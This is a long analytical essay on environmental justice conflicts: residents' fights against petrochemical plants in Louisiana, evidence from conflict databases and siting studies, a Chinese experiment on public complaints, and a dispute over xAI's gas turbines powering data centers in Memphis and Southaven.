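Few people in Diamond worked for Shell, but many white residents on the other side of town did, and most of them showed little interest in leaving. The Peruvian and Italian towns were split in a similar way, but in Norco the people without jobs at the plant got what they asked for. They had no court order, and Shell hardly needed their labor. But Shell sold gasoline under its own name to millions of drivers who could buy it from another company, so its managers may have worried more about bad publicity than managers at an industrial chemical company would.

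The buyout was also probably cheap compared with rebuilding or closing the plant. Shell promised to reduce its emissions too, but the buyout didn't depend on that. Ten years later, the refinery accidentally released chemicals. Diamond's former residents had moved away by then, but people still living in Norco were exposed. According to Simon and colleagues, 21 percent of the Norco residents whom researchers interviewed reported irritated airways, and 18 percent reported irritated eyes.

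Other Black residents in the region never got an offer. In Freetown, a St. James Parish community founded by formerly enslaved people, residents told a researcher that petrochemical companies had bought out their white neighbors but not them. Hirschman's account of exit suggests that a partial buyout can leave the remaining households worse off.

### Reserve: the suit ended before the plant did

The plant near Reserve, in St. John the Baptist Parish, made neoprene, a synthetic rubber used in wetsuits and car parts. The process released chloroprene, which the EPA considers a likely cause of cancer. The Japanese company Denka bought the plant from DuPont in November 2015. The next month the EPA published modeled cancer risks for the whole country, and the highest were in the neighborhoods around the plant, which was near an elementary school.

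Residents formed Concerned Citizens of St. John and asked for emissions low enough to meet the EPA's guideline of 0.2 micrograms per cubic meter, which again corresponds to a lifetime risk of 100 in a million. Denka argued that the agency had greatly overestimated the danger and asked it to revise the figure, without success. But the company agreed with the state in 2017 to cut emissions by 85 percent, and it spent more than $30 million on equipment. Publishing a modeled risk, before anyone had counted cancer cases, therefore helped produce a large reduction, although concentrations at nearby monitors still exceeded the guideline.

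In February 2023 the federal government sued Denka under the Clean Air Act's provision on imminent and substantial dangers to health. The suit might have produced an order to cut emissions quickly, but the new Trump administration dropped it in March 2025, before trial. The administration presented this as part of ending the previous government's environmental justice programs.

Denka suspended production two months later anyway. According to Chemical Processing's *Denka suspends US chloroprene rubber production, cites emissions cost pressures*, the reasons in the company's 13 May statement included the cost of installing and running pollution controls, a shortage of qualified staff, higher energy and raw material prices, and falling production. Demand for the rubber was also weak. Associated Press' *Louisiana plant at the center of an environmental justice fight halts operations* gives the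 cost of reducing pollution as the main reason, and notes that Denka called the required controls "unfair and targeted".

Press reports put the plant's loss for the year at $109 million. European Rubber Journal's *Denka records €100m extraordinary loss, halts US chloroprene rubber production* (2025) describes a loss of 16.1 billion yen, about the same amount, as an impairment of the plant's facilities. This means Denka reduced the facilities' value in its accounts because it no longer expected to earn that money from them. An impairment is different from spending $109 million more than the plant took in.

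Campaigners treated the suspension as their victory. *In Louisiana's Cancer Alley, a Deserved Reprieve for St. John Residents*, by Earthjustice, a law organization that works with residents, says it followed nearly a decade in which they marched, sued and traveled abroad to confront the company. They deserve some of the credit, since the pollution controls would probably have cost less without their campaign. But Denka had an obvious reason to blame regulators rather than its own management or its market. By May the suit was over and the EPA had invited companies to apply for exemptions from new pollution rules, so a profitable plant might have waited for relief. Most likely, pollution costs finished off a business that was already in trouble, much as a court order finished off a shrinking steelworks in Taranto.

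Denka hadn't ruled out selling or restarting its chloroprene plant. In August 2025 it was removing hazardous materials and putting the equipment into a "safe status", according to European Rubber Journal's *Denka "bringing down" US chloroprene plant amid regulatory, cost pressures* (2025).

### Protection that depended on Washington

The suit against Denka was one of several federal protections that residents gained in the early 2020s and then lost. In October 2022 the EPA sent two state departments a 56-page letter of concern. SEJ's *EPA Says Louisiana Regulation Of Air Pollution May Violate Civil Rights* recounts the agency's initial finding that the departments might be breaking civil rights law by letting Black residents bear more than their share of the pollution. Louisiana sued the EPA in May 2023, and the agency closed its investigation the next month without requiring any changes.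 A federal judge later barred it from enforcing that kind of civil rights rule in Louisiana. The investigation began and ended under the same president, and it ended because a state with good lawyers could resist.

In April 2024 the EPA issued a broader rule for about 200 chemical plants nationwide. It limited emissions of ethylene oxide and chloroprene and required many plants to monitor several pollutants at their fence lines. The agency expected the rule to cut emissions of the two chemicals from covered equipment by nearly 80 percent. In July 2025 President Trump exempted about 50 plants, many of them in Louisiana and Texas, for two years beyond the original deadlines.

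The Clean Air Act allows such an exemption when national security calls for it and the necessary technology isn't available. The proclamation said both conditions were met, although the EPA had concluded only a year earlier that the technology was available. Companies can fairly complain that the deadlines were short and that equipment takes time to order and install. But nobody had to prove to a court in advance that a particular plant couldn't comply, and residents had no say.

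Georgia's farmers also depended on an outside government, which was slow to use its power over the Ducktown smelters. But a Supreme Court injunction would have survived the next election. In Louisiana, the federal government was a powerful ally for about three years, but a later government could easily take back most of what it gave residents. Changes to equipment were harder to reverse, and Denka's earlier emissions reductions stayed in place after the suit ended.

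The state government's position changed much less. Governors of both parties have courted petrochemical plants. A 2024 state law made it harder for residents to do what Diamond had done with its buckets. It limits how community groups can use readings from cheaper air monitors to allege that a plant is breaking pollution rules, and groups that violate the law face heavy fines.

### Plants that nobody had built yet

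In 1996 Shintech, a subsidiary of a Japanese chemical company, proposed a $700 million complex to make PVC plastic in Convent, St. James Parish. The company promised 165 permanent jobs, and some Black residents and leaders supported the project. Others formed St. James Citizens for Jobs and the Environment, which Tulane's law clinic represented. The group filed a civil rights complaint with the EPA and contested the state's permits. In September 1997 the EPA objected to the air permit and sent it back to the state.

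A year later Shintech gave up on Convent and chose a site upriver in Iberville Parish for a smaller plant. It seems to have moved because of permit delays, which residents had caused. The company still wanted to make PVC in Louisiana, so a weak market can't explain the move. But Shintech later expanded greatly at the new site, so Convent's victory moved the pollution more than it prevented it. The backlash was also severe. The state's governor had attacked the Tulane clinic, and in 1998 Louisiana's Supreme Court restricted which community groups student lawyers could represent.

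The Chinese company Wanhua wanted to build a plant in the same parish to make an ingredient for polyurethane foam. The process uses phosgene, a gas that armies used as a weapon in the First World War. The parish planning commission approved the project in 2019, but residents appealed to the parish council. Opponents included RISE St. James, a group that retired teacher Sharon Lavigne had founded the year before. Wanhua withdrew its application that September. Its expected costs had risen sharply, and the United States and China were in a trade war, so the company might have withdrawn even without opposition. Residents can still claim to have kept the decision open until the project's finances worsened.

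According to The Lens, the Taiwanese company Formosa Plastics abandoned a plan for a plant in Wallace, a historically Black community in St. John the Baptist Parish, after fierce opposition in the 1990s. In 2018 it chose another historically Black community, Welcome, 18 miles upriver, for a $9.4 billion plastics complex.

Louisiana issued the air permits in January 2020. RISE St. James and several environmental organizations challenged them in state court and, in a separate federal case, challenged a permit to build on wetlands. The Army Corps of Engineers, which had issued the wetlands permit, suspended it and in August 2021 ordered a full environmental review. DeSmog's *Army Corps Orders Environmental Review of Proposed Formosa Plastics Plant* (2021) called the review a significant blow to the project.

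In 2022 the state court canceled Formosa's air permits, a ruling one campaigner called "the nail in the coffin" in Earthjustice's *Louisiana Court Vacates Air Permits for Formosa's Massive Petrochemical Complex*. According to Louisiana Law Blog, the judge held that regulators couldn't know residents' cancer risk without adding Formosa's ethylene oxide and benzene to what other plants already released. This is sensible, because a new plant that adds a cancer risk of 30 in a million looks acceptable by itself, but not where existing plants already account for 90 in a million.

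An appeals court restored Formosa's permits in January 2024, though it accepted that the state's duty to protect the environment includes considering environmental justice, according to the law firm Liskow. Formosa had still not started building the main complex. It had put off major construction in 2020, saying the pandemic made costs hard to estimate (Hydrocarbon Processing's *Formosa Plastics defers construction on its Sunshine petrochemicals project in Louisiana*). Since then, a worldwide glut of plastics has made such a large investment less attractive.

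An air permit of this type lapses if construction doesn't begin in time. On 6 January 2026, the state gave Formosa its fourth extension. Bloomberg Government's *Formosa Permit Extension Spurs Suit from Cancer Alley Groups* (2026) reports that opponents sued again in February, arguing that the state had relied on an outdated air analysis. The extensions let the company keep its permit while it waits for a better market, much as Doe Run's extensions let it put off an acid plant, but Formosa's plant hasn't been built, so nobody is breathing its emissions during the delay.

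| Dispute | How residents fought | Result | What probably decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, Norco (existing) | Lawsuit, air samples, publicity | Buyout in 2002 | Publicity, and a remedy Shell could afford |
| Denka, Reserve (existing) | Protests, lawsuits, pressure on the EPA | Large cut in emissions, then suspension in 2025 | Weak business and pollution costs |
| Shintech, Convent (proposed) | Civil rights complaint, permit challenge | Moved upriver in 1998 | Opposition that delayed permits |
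| Wanhua, St. James (proposed) | Appeal to the parish council | Withdrew in 2019 | Higher costs, perhaps with help from opposition |
| Formosa, St. James (proposed) | Suits over state and federal permits | Unbuilt as of February 2026 | Delay by opponents, then a poor market |

None of the three proposed plants opened where its owner first wanted it, while the existing plants polluted their neighbors for decades. That fits the general finding that early opposition succeeds more often, because before construction an owner can still take the money elsewhere, and prices might fall during each year of delay. Once a plant is running, delay favors the owner, who keeps earning money during litigation.

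But the three are famous partly because they failed. Another Chinese company, Yuhuang, also chose St. James Parish for a methanol plant, which opened in 2021 after the American company Koch took it over.

### Jobs and taxes

The main arguments for the plants are jobs and public money. Louisiana Economic Development's *Formosa Selects St. James Parish for $9.4 Billion Chemical Manufacturing Complex*, the state's announcement, estimated 8,000 peak construction jobs and promised billions of dollars in earnings and business purchases over the following decades. The company planned about 1,200 permanent jobs in a parish of about 20,000 people. Supporters also expected $500 million in local spending. This was a serious offer for a rural parish with few other large employers, and officials who turned it down would have had to find money for schools and roads elsewhere.

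The public would have paid for part of Formosa's plant. The state gave the company a $12 million grant, according to WWNO's *St. James Plastic Manufacturing Mega-Plant Could Be Canceled*, and Louisiana exempts new manufacturing plants from most local property tax for up to ten years. Officials argue that a plant built elsewhere would pay the parish nothing. That argument holds only if the company would not come without the tax break, and chemical companies also want the river, the pipelines and the cheap natural gas.

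The people who live closest to the plants also may not get the jobs. A later study that Terrell worked on looked at 30 states with large petrochemical industries and found people of color underrepresented in the highest-paying jobs, with the largest gaps in Louisiana and Texas (Baton Rouge Business Report's *A new Tulane study highlights disparity in the petrochemical industry*). Differences in training may explain part of this.

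Formosa's budget comes to nearly $8 million for each permanent job, and Denka employed 250 people at the end of 2024. Such plants need few workers for their output and can recruit them from anywhere within driving distance. Residents therefore have little of the leverage that steelworkers had in Taranto, but they are also freer to oppose a plant because so few of them would lose a paycheck.

### The suit against St. James Parish

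In March 2023, two residents' groups, RISE St. James and Inclusive Louisiana, and a Baptist church sued the parish government over all the plants together instead of fighting them one at a time. They say the parish has steered petrochemical plants into its two majority-Black districts for decades while protecting white areas. A 2014 land-use plan marked land for future industrial use in places where Black residents lived. The groups want a federal court to forbid new petrochemical plants in those districts.

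The parish denies discriminating. It first argued that the residents had sued too late because the plan was nine years old, and the trial judge agreed in November 2023. In April 2025, a federal appeals court sent the case back to the trial court, reasoning that the residents were complaining about a continuing practice as well as an old plan. If the residents win, they would have a right that applies before a company chooses a site and doesn't depend on who is president.

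The parish council has refused the residents' requests for a moratorium on petrochemical plants. In 2022 it passed one on large solar farms, after people complained that the panels might lower their property values.

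## What conflict databases, exposure statistics and a field experiment show

Louisiana's abandoned chemical projects suggest that residents do better when they start opposing a project before construction, but a few famous disputes can't show how often that works. To find out, researchers have studied databases of thousands of conflicts and census records of who lives near pollution. In an experiment in China, volunteers complained about factories that researchers had picked at random.

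### How often opponents stop a project

The largest collection of such disputes is the Environmental Justice Atlas, an online database that academics and activists started in 2011. Each entry covers a conflict over one project, such as a mine, a dam or an incinerator. Contributors fill in a standard form from news reports, court papers and other published sources, and a team at the Autonomous University of Barcelona checks each entry. *Environmental conflicts and defenders* (Scheidel, Del Bene and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the 2,743 entries the team had approved by late March 2019. Half of the conflicts had begun in 2008 or later.

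In 11 percent of these conflicts the project was dead by the time of the analysis. The rate varied with when opponents started and what they did:

| Conflicts | Projects canceled |
|---|---|
| All | 11% |
| Opposition began before construction | 17% |
| Opponents used fewer than five forms of protest | 7% |
| Opponents used ten or more forms of protest | 16% |
| Opponents filed lawsuits and formal objections to the impact assessment | 15.5% |
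| Early opposition, ten or more forms of protest, lawsuits and formal objections together | 26.7% |

An impact assessment is a study of a project's likely effects, which many governments require before they approve the project. Forms of protest include petitions, marches, road blockades, boycotts and reports that present the residents' case. The cancellation rate was 17 percent for early opposition and about half that when people organized only after work had begun or after they had felt the damage. Filing lawsuits without a formal objection made no statistically significant difference.

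The 26.7 percent comes from 101 conflicts, of which 27 ended in cancellation. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anything from about 19 to 36 percent. So even opponents who started early and tried nearly everything usually failed to get the project canceled.

Cancellation is a narrow definition of winning, though. If a campaign makes a smelter install an acid plant, the neighbors breathe less smoke even though no project was canceled. Scheidel and colleagues found environmental improvements in 12 percent of conflicts and negotiated alternatives, such as a new route for a pipeline, in 10 percent. The definition also counts a canceled wind farm the same as a canceled coal mine.

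These percentages describe the Atlas, which may not resemble the world's conflicts as a whole. It is a convenience sample, containing only conflicts that somebody knew about and wrote up, because nobody has a full list from which to draw a random sample. Central Asia, Central Africa and parts of Russia have few entries. Contributors may never hear about companies that quietly withdrew after one bad town meeting, which would make the true cancellation rate higher than 11 percent. But activists may also be more likely to write up victories than defeats, which would make it lower, and it is hard to say which tendency is stronger.

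The Atlas also normally includes a case only if people protested. It would have left out Gary, Indiana, during the years when residents didn't challenge U.S. Steel. The Atlas can therefore help researchers compare ways of fighting, but they can't use it to measure how much better people do by fighting than by keeping quiet.

### Why early opposition does better

This is partly because, before construction, a project still needs permits and loans that opponents can contest. Its owner has also spent less money, and there is more time to work out an alternative.

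But Scheidel and colleagues point out that people who organize early usually know more about the risks and have better access to information and useful contacts. A town that learns about a smelter two years before construction starts may have a lawyer who reads planning notices, or a resident with a relative on the council. Such a town might have done fairly well against a working smelter too. If so, early opposition is partly a sign of a well-connected community, and a poorly connected one wouldn't double its chances just by starting sooner.

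Owners also abandon many proposals because prices fall or a bank pulls out, whether or not anybody protests. They have much less reason to close a plant that is making money. Suppose that without any opposition, owners would drop 10 of every 100 proposed projects but close only 2 of every 100 working ones. With cancellation rates of 17 percent for early opposition and 8 percent for late opposition, early opponents would have stopped 7 projects in 100 and late opponents 6. The advantage of starting early would shrink from 9 percentage points to 1. I made up the 10 and the 2, and the Atlas can't supply the real numbers because it leaves out projects that nobody opposed.

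Even so, the timing effect is probably real. *Understanding activist perceptions of environmental justice success in mining resistance movements*, a statistical study of 346 mining conflicts, also found that early mobilization was associated with success, after adjusting for features of the mine, the company and the conflict. This is not fully independent evidence, because those conflicts also come from the Atlas, and "success" there means what activists considered a success. The adjustments also don't account for political connections, such as a cousin on the council. The Louisiana cases are better evidence because they show how the effect happens. Permit delays, for example, sent Shintech to another parish while it still wanted to build.

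### When the harm has already begun

Early opposition is hardest where people most need it. Residents can see a dam coming, but they may not learn what is in their water until somebody falls ill. Contributors had reported damage to health in 1,157 of the 3,033 Atlas conflicts that Navas, D’Alisa and Martínez-Alier (2022) studied in *The role of working-class communities and the slow violence of toxic pollution*. These health conflicts made up 69 percent of the disputes in which people organized to demand reparations, but only 16 percent of those in which they organized in advance.

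Health conflicts also had worse outcomes. Navas and colleagues report that health conflicts made up 47 percent of the failures and 24 percent of the successes. This means contributors judged about 10 percent of health conflicts successful, compared with about 20 percent of other conflicts.

Part of this gap follows from the definitions. A conflict counted as a health conflict only if the damage had already occurred. A town that kept a smelter from opening would have no lead poisoning to report, so it would fall into the other group and raise that group's success rate. The rest probably arises because it is hard to prove what made people ill and to remove some contaminants. People in these conflicts were often reluctant to call even closing a plant a success, because the contamination remained, as it did in La Oroya.

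Navas and colleagues cite Minamata as an example of people organizing for reparations after the damage. That is true of the patients, who couldn't have campaigned in advance against an unknown disease, but local fishermen had complained about the plant decades earlier. Records may understate how common early complaints were, because nobody connected them with the illness that came later.

The same data complicate the picture from La Oroya and Taranto, where many workers fought to keep the plants open. Of the Atlas conflicts in which industrial workers took part, 71 percent were health conflicts, compared with 38 percent of all conflicts. Workers are often the first to fall ill. In Catalonia, where three companies made asbestos products for much of the twentieth century, a dispute about disease in the factories later spread to residents who had inhaled the fibers. The Atlas figures can't show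 how often workers take the polluter's side, because they count only the groups that mobilized against a project.

### Allies and the danger of protesting

More allies also seem to help. *Network effects in environmental justice struggles* (Aydin, Ozkaynak and colleagues, 2017) covers 346 mining conflicts from the Atlas involving 1,092 organizations, from village associations to international charities. The study linked two organizations if both had worked on the same conflict. Campaigns with more organizations tended to do better, and so did organizations linked to well-connected ones. Atlas contributors had called 21 percent of these conflicts a success and 46 percent a failure, and were unsure about the rest.

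This fits the idea that outside allies raise the chance of success, but the same pattern would appear if allies, such as international charities, chose campaigns that were likely to win anyway. Aydin and colleagues also found that two conflicts with an organization or a company in common tended to end alike. Activists may have passed on what they had learned, or some mining companies may have given in more readily than others. At Ducktown, the London directors approved an acid plant only after Georgia had won, which is better evidence that an ally can change a result, though it is a single case.

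In 13 percent of the 2,743 conflicts, at least one opponent of the project was killed. The figure was 19 percent where Indigenous people took part and 8 percent where they did not. Activists faced physical violence in 18 percent of conflicts, and in 20 percent the authorities used measures such as imprisonment or prosecution without clear charges.

These are shares of conflicts, not people, so they don't measure the risk to an individual protester. They also don't show that killers singled out Indigenous people for being Indigenous. Killings were most common in disputes over mining and land, occurring in about one in five, and Indigenous people may take part in more of those disputes. Scheidel and colleagues compared the rates without adjusting for industry. News coverage of a murder also makes it more likely that somebody will add the conflict to the Atlas. But the Atlas has little information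 from war zones, where killings may be more frequent and less likely to make the news.

A more recent analysis by Scheidel, Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues (2023) covered 3,081 conflicts and found that at least 34 percent affected Indigenous peoples, often through the loss of land or livelihoods. It measured these losses but not which campaigns succeeded, so it doesn't show whether the violence suppressed opposition. A killing may end a campaign before it reaches court, and fear of violence may keep a town from starting one.

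### Where companies expect little resistance

A town can also keep a plant out without protesting, if the company expects opposition there and builds elsewhere. Conflict databases would not include such cases, but their effect should be visible in where plants are built.

Hamilton (1995), in *Testing for environmental racism*, examined the plans of American hazardous waste companies for 1987 to 1992. In the zip codes where they planned to add capacity, an average of 25 percent of residents were not white, compared with 18 percent where they planned no net expansion. He considered whether companies or politicians were prejudiced, whether richer and better-educated people were willing to pay more for clean surroundings, and whether some communities were more likely to organize and make a site expensive for the company. The likelihood of organized opposition, which he estimated from voter turnout,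 best explained the companies' choices.

Mancur Olson's theory would predict this. If some groups can't organize, a company that wants to avoid trouble will look for them. Voter turnout is a rough measure of the ability to organize, though, because a place where many people vote may also have more homeowners, or expensive land that a waste company would avoid anyway.

Mohai and Saha (2015), in *Which came first, people or pollution?*, tested whether poor families had moved in for cheap housing after the plants opened, which would mean the pattern had nothing to do with political weakness. They studied 319 hazardous waste facilities that opened in the United States between 1966 and 1995, using the census nearest to each opening date to compare people living within 3 kilometers of the site with people farther away. In every part of the period, people of color made up a larger share of the population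 near the site at about the time it opened. The neighborhoods kept changing afterward, but mostly in the direction they had been changing for a decade or two. So companies seem to have chosen neighborhoods that were already in transition.

Earlier national studies had found little sign of this, and the reason is a good example of how much a method can hide. Those studies compared the census tract that contained a facility with all the other tracts. But the tracts with facilities ranged from less than a tenth of a square mile to more than 7,500 square miles, and almost half of the facilities stood within a quarter of a mile of a tract's edge. A family across the road from the incinerator could count as living away from it, while a rancher fifty miles off in the same tract counted as a neighbor. When Mohai and Saha applied the old method to their own facilities, the racial differences at the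 time of opening shrank and sometimes reversed. (Hamilton's zip codes have a similar weakness, which may have hidden part of the difference he was measuring.)

Mohai and Saha conclude that racial discrimination and a "path of least resistance" best explain the pattern. This is an inference, because they didn't observe companies choosing sites. Their list also began with facilities that were still operating in 1999. If white neighborhoods had been better at getting facilities closed, the remaining ones would be disproportionately in Black and Hispanic neighborhoods even if companies had originally spread them evenly. That would still reflect a difference in power, but one that residents used after the facilities opened.

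In either case, the Atlas understates what some communities can do. The places with the most leverage may have few conflicts because companies avoid them.

### A standard that didn't wait for complaints

Residents sometimes get cleaner air without organizing locally. The best evidence concerns fine particles, which are bits of soot and other matter small enough to travel deep into the lungs. In *What Caused Racial Disparities in Particulate Exposure to Fall?*, Currie, Voorheis and Walker (2023) compared the exposure of Black and non-Hispanic white Americans by matching census answers to pollution estimates for each square kilometer of the mainland United States. Other scientists had built those estimates from satellite images, ground monitors and computer models. In 2000, the air Black Americans breathed contained about 1.5 micrograms more fine particles per cubic meter than the air white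 Americans breathed. By 2015, the difference was about 0.5 micrograms.

Narrowing the gap by one microgram is a small gain in health, worth about three weeks of life expectancy by the estimate that Currie and colleagues use. Their study is useful here because they could work out why the gap narrowed. The air had improved most in areas where many Black people already lived. Almost none of the narrowing came from income or from people moving house, although white Americans were gradually moving to more urban and more polluted places.

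More than 60 percent of the narrowing came from the federal Clean Air Act, which had introduced national limits on fine particles. Currie and colleagues compared areas that newly came under regulation with other areas, before and after the change. The limits put the most pressure on areas that exceeded them, which had larger Black populations. A neighborhood in one of these areas could benefit without finding a lawyer or filling a meeting hall.

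This avoids the problem Olson described, at least locally, although somebody had to organize nationally to get the law. It is also the opposite of the EPA's complaint-based approach to industrial odors. Of the five conditions from the theories, it supports the one about enforceable rights, but here regulators did most of the enforcing and residents held the right only loosely.

The result doesn't carry over to every sacrifice zone. The gap between national averages can narrow while the street beside one plant stays as polluted as ever, and limits on fine particles don't cover lead in the soil or ethylene oxide in the air. The satellite-based estimates also understate pollution in the most polluted places, so the true gap may be larger. Exposure fell by a similar percentage for both groups. It fell by more micrograms for Black Americans because their exposure was higher to begin with, so progress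 was much smaller in relative terms.

### Complaints about factories chosen at random

In all of these studies, the towns that protest early, find allies or vote in large numbers also differ from other towns in ways that nobody has measured, and those differences could explain the outcomes. An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning help at random.

Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, ran a field experiment in China from May to December 2020. It covered 24,620 large industrial polluters, which together produced more than 75 percent of the country's industrial emissions. Automatic monitors record each firm's emissions, and the government publishes the readings online every hour, so both regulators and the public can see violations. In 2019, about a third of the firms broke a pollution standard at least once.

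The researchers randomly assigned each firm to one of three groups. If a firm in the control group, about a seventh of the total, broke a standard, they did nothing. If a firm in the second group, also about a seventh, broke one, a volunteer posted a complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and tagged the local environmental regulator. If one of the remaining firms did, a volunteer complained privately, through a direct message, a government website or hotline, or a phone call to the firm. The public and private complaints had essentially the same content. Volunteers filed 2,941 of them, and each took less than five minutes.

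A firm in the control group was in violation on 0.94 percent of days, or about 3.4 days a year. Private complaints cut that rate by 24 percent, to about 2.6 days a year, and public complaints cut it by 62 percent, to about 1.3 days. Public complaints also lowered the average concentration of sulfur dioxide in the firms' emissions by 12.2 percent and lowered average chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, by 3.7 percent. Private complaints had much smaller effects on emissions, too small to distinguish from chance.

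Random assignment makes these figures much easier to interpret than those from the Atlas. If residents had chosen the targets, they might have picked firms that were about to clean up anyway. Chance spread firms with nervous managers, well-connected neighbors or a strict local regulator about evenly among groups of thousands, so these differences can't explain why the group with public complaints did so much better.

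The researchers also tested whether regulators had only shifted their attention from some firms to others. They assigned 95 percent of firms to receive complaints in some cities and 70 percent in others. If inspectors had neglected the remaining firms, those firms should have polluted more in the cities with more complaints, but there was no sign that they did. Sulfur dioxide in the outdoor air was about 3.5 percent lower in the cities with more complaints, although the statistical evidence for that is weak.

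The complaints gave the Chinese regulators no new facts about the violations, because they already had hourly measurements from equipment their own ministry supervised. Yet the violations went on until somebody complained in public. This is the clearest evidence so far that proof of a violation often isn't enough. The officials at Minamata could at least argue about which metal was responsible.

Public complaints changed what regulators expected to happen if they did nothing. Regulators told the researchers that local politicians wanted growth and expected them to be lenient with important firms, but that a protest could end an official's career. To test whether visibility mattered, the researchers paid a company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the public posts. Regulators became about 40 percent more likely to reply, and the chance of a documented inspection rose by more than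 60 percent. Threatening in a private message to go to higher officials made no measurable difference, perhaps because those officials could already see many of the complaints.

This resembles Charles Tilly's account of rulers who make concessions when resistance becomes burdensome. The residents had influence if they might make trouble, or if officials thought they might, whether or not anyone needed them as workers.

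The effects may well be smaller elsewhere. When the researchers went along on inspections, they found that almost all the large firms already owned the pollution-control equipment they needed, but managers sometimes switched it off to save energy. A firm could therefore often resolve a public complaint by turning a machine back on, whereas the smelter in La Oroya needed new acid plants. The complaints also concerned only illegal pollution, so a factory that made people ill while staying within the limits would have received none.

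The method might also become less effective over time. The effect grew over the first months and then leveled off, but the experiment lasted only eight months. If thousands of volunteers kept posting complaints and no protests followed, regulators might learn to ignore the complaints. Buntaine and colleagues studied only one country, and officials who worry less about unrest, or more about losing an election, could respond quite differently.

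### Why the databases and the case histories disagree about lawsuits

The statistics mostly agree with the case histories on timing and on the limits of proof, but they appear to conflict on lawsuits. Courts stopped or moved most of the Salt Lake Valley smelters and pushed a reluctant company at Ducktown into building an acid plant. In Taranto, the government overrode a court's attempt to stop the steelworks' hot area in 2012, but the shutdown of the blast furnaces began in November 2026 after a second court order. Yet in the Atlas, opponents who filed lawsuits without formally objecting to the impact assessment had no statistically significant advantage in getting projects canceled.

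One reason is that case histories tend to cover dramatic rulings. If a database had included all the landowners' suits around Ducktown along with Georgia's, the average lawsuit there would also have looked nearly useless.

The choice of outcome also matters. Neither Ducktown nor Trail would count as a cancellation, because the smelters stayed open, so this measure would miss anything Georgia achieved by winning in the Supreme Court. The Atlas also includes lawsuits over money, land titles and customary rights, which might succeed completely without stopping a project.

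Its figures on court results suggest that this happens often. In the 1,220 conflicts with lawsuits, opponents won at least once in court in 34 percent, or about 415, and lost at least once in 18 percent. (Some had both, and many had neither.) Only about 300 of all the conflicts in the Atlas ended in cancellation. Even if opponents had won in court in every one of those, which is very unlikely, there would still be roughly 100 conflicts in which they won in court and the project survived, as happened in La Oroya.

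People may also sue mainly when petitions and meetings have failed. Lawsuits would then be most common in the hardest fights, and could appear to make no difference even when they helped. The 15.5 percent cancellation rate for lawsuits combined with formal objections probably overstates how much that combination helps. Opponents usually object to an impact assessment before construction, so part of the success may come from starting early.

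Even with these limitations, the Atlas is useful evidence that filing a lawsuit doesn't usually double the chance of cancellation, because a sample this large should have shown an effect of that size. A resident who sues over a working plant can probably expect, at best, some money or a partial cleanup. The case histories suggest that a better outcome is more likely when the court can order the plant to change and the government lets the order stand, but both conditions are uncommon.

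An experiment could in principle settle the matter, but researchers can't randomly assign ten-year lawsuits the way they can five-minute complaints. It would be easier to go back through the 1,220 conflicts and sort them by what the judge ordered and whether anyone obeyed.

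## AI data centers and the people who live beside them

An AI data center is a warehouse full of computer chips that needs a lot of electricity and cooling. The generators that power the chips can give off smoke. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first as of November, with computing equipment that can draw about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is second at 946 megawatts, not counting its cooling. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

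The Colossus 2 data center belongs to xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, which makes the Grok chatbot and is now part of SpaceX. Anthropic, a rival AI company, also uses the site. Much of the site's electricity comes from gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where residents, regulators and two branches of the federal government have disagreed about whether the turbines may run.

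### A neighborhood that had already stopped a pipeline

The dispute began in southwest Memphis, where xAI opened its first Colossus data center in 2024 in a former appliance factory. Formerly enslaved people founded Boxtown, a few miles away, after the Civil War and built some of their homes from old railroad boxcars. An oil refinery, a steel mill and a power plant later opened in the same part of the city. A 2013 study of toxic air pollutants had already put the cancer risk in southwest Memphis at about four times the national average.

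Boxtown's residents had recently won a fight against two companies that wanted to run an oil pipeline through the neighborhood. One of the companies' representatives had called the route "a point of least resistance". Residents organized, and in 2021 the companies dropped the project, blaming lower oil production during the pandemic. Market conditions may therefore have helped the residents, as they did against Wanhua in Louisiana.

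The pipeline's owners needed land and permits before they could build, so residents had more than a year to organize. They had almost no time to organize against the data center. xAI says it built the first phase in 122 days, and because the local grid couldn't supply enough power that quickly, it brought in gas turbines on trailers. By the spring of 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 of them. The county health department had treated them as temporary equipment that needed no permit. In July 2025, after turbines had been running for about a year, it issued a permit for 15.

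### The power plant in Southaven

For Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines in Mississippi, "possibly to secure faster approval", according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI it needed no permit, because each turbine sat on a trailer and would stay less than twelve months. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI began with 18 turbines that summer and had 57 by June 2026.

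Early in 2026 the EPA ruled that turbines like these need permits before they can run. Nearly two weeks later, a journalist's drone with a thermal camera filmed unpermitted turbines running at the plant (Simon, 2026, *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*). So the state, the EPA and the company all knew what was happening, but the pollution continued, as it did at the Chinese factories whose emissions regulators could see every hour.

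The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and a subsidiary in April 2026 over 27 turbines the companies had installed by then. It asked the court to order pollution controls and to stop the unpermitted turbines. The NAACP could sue without waiting for a regulator to act because the Clean Air Act lets private citizens take polluters to court.

In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit, and Mississippi's governor and the Defense Department's chief AI officer supported the request. The Justice Department argued in its filing that the NAACP "threatens American national, economic, and energy security" by trying to cut off power for AI that the military uses (quoted in Mississippi Free Press, 2026). Italy made a similar argument when it declared the Taranto steelworks a plant of strategic national interest. The fact that a sudden shutdown could disrupt something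 the armed forces rely on is a reason to phase in pollution controls, not to prevent a court from considering them.

Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but ruled on October 19 that the government couldn't end it. The Justice Department also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it could end the case, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026). On October 30 the judge refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines weren't exempt as mobile sources and rejected the company's argument that citizen suits are unconstitutional, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026).

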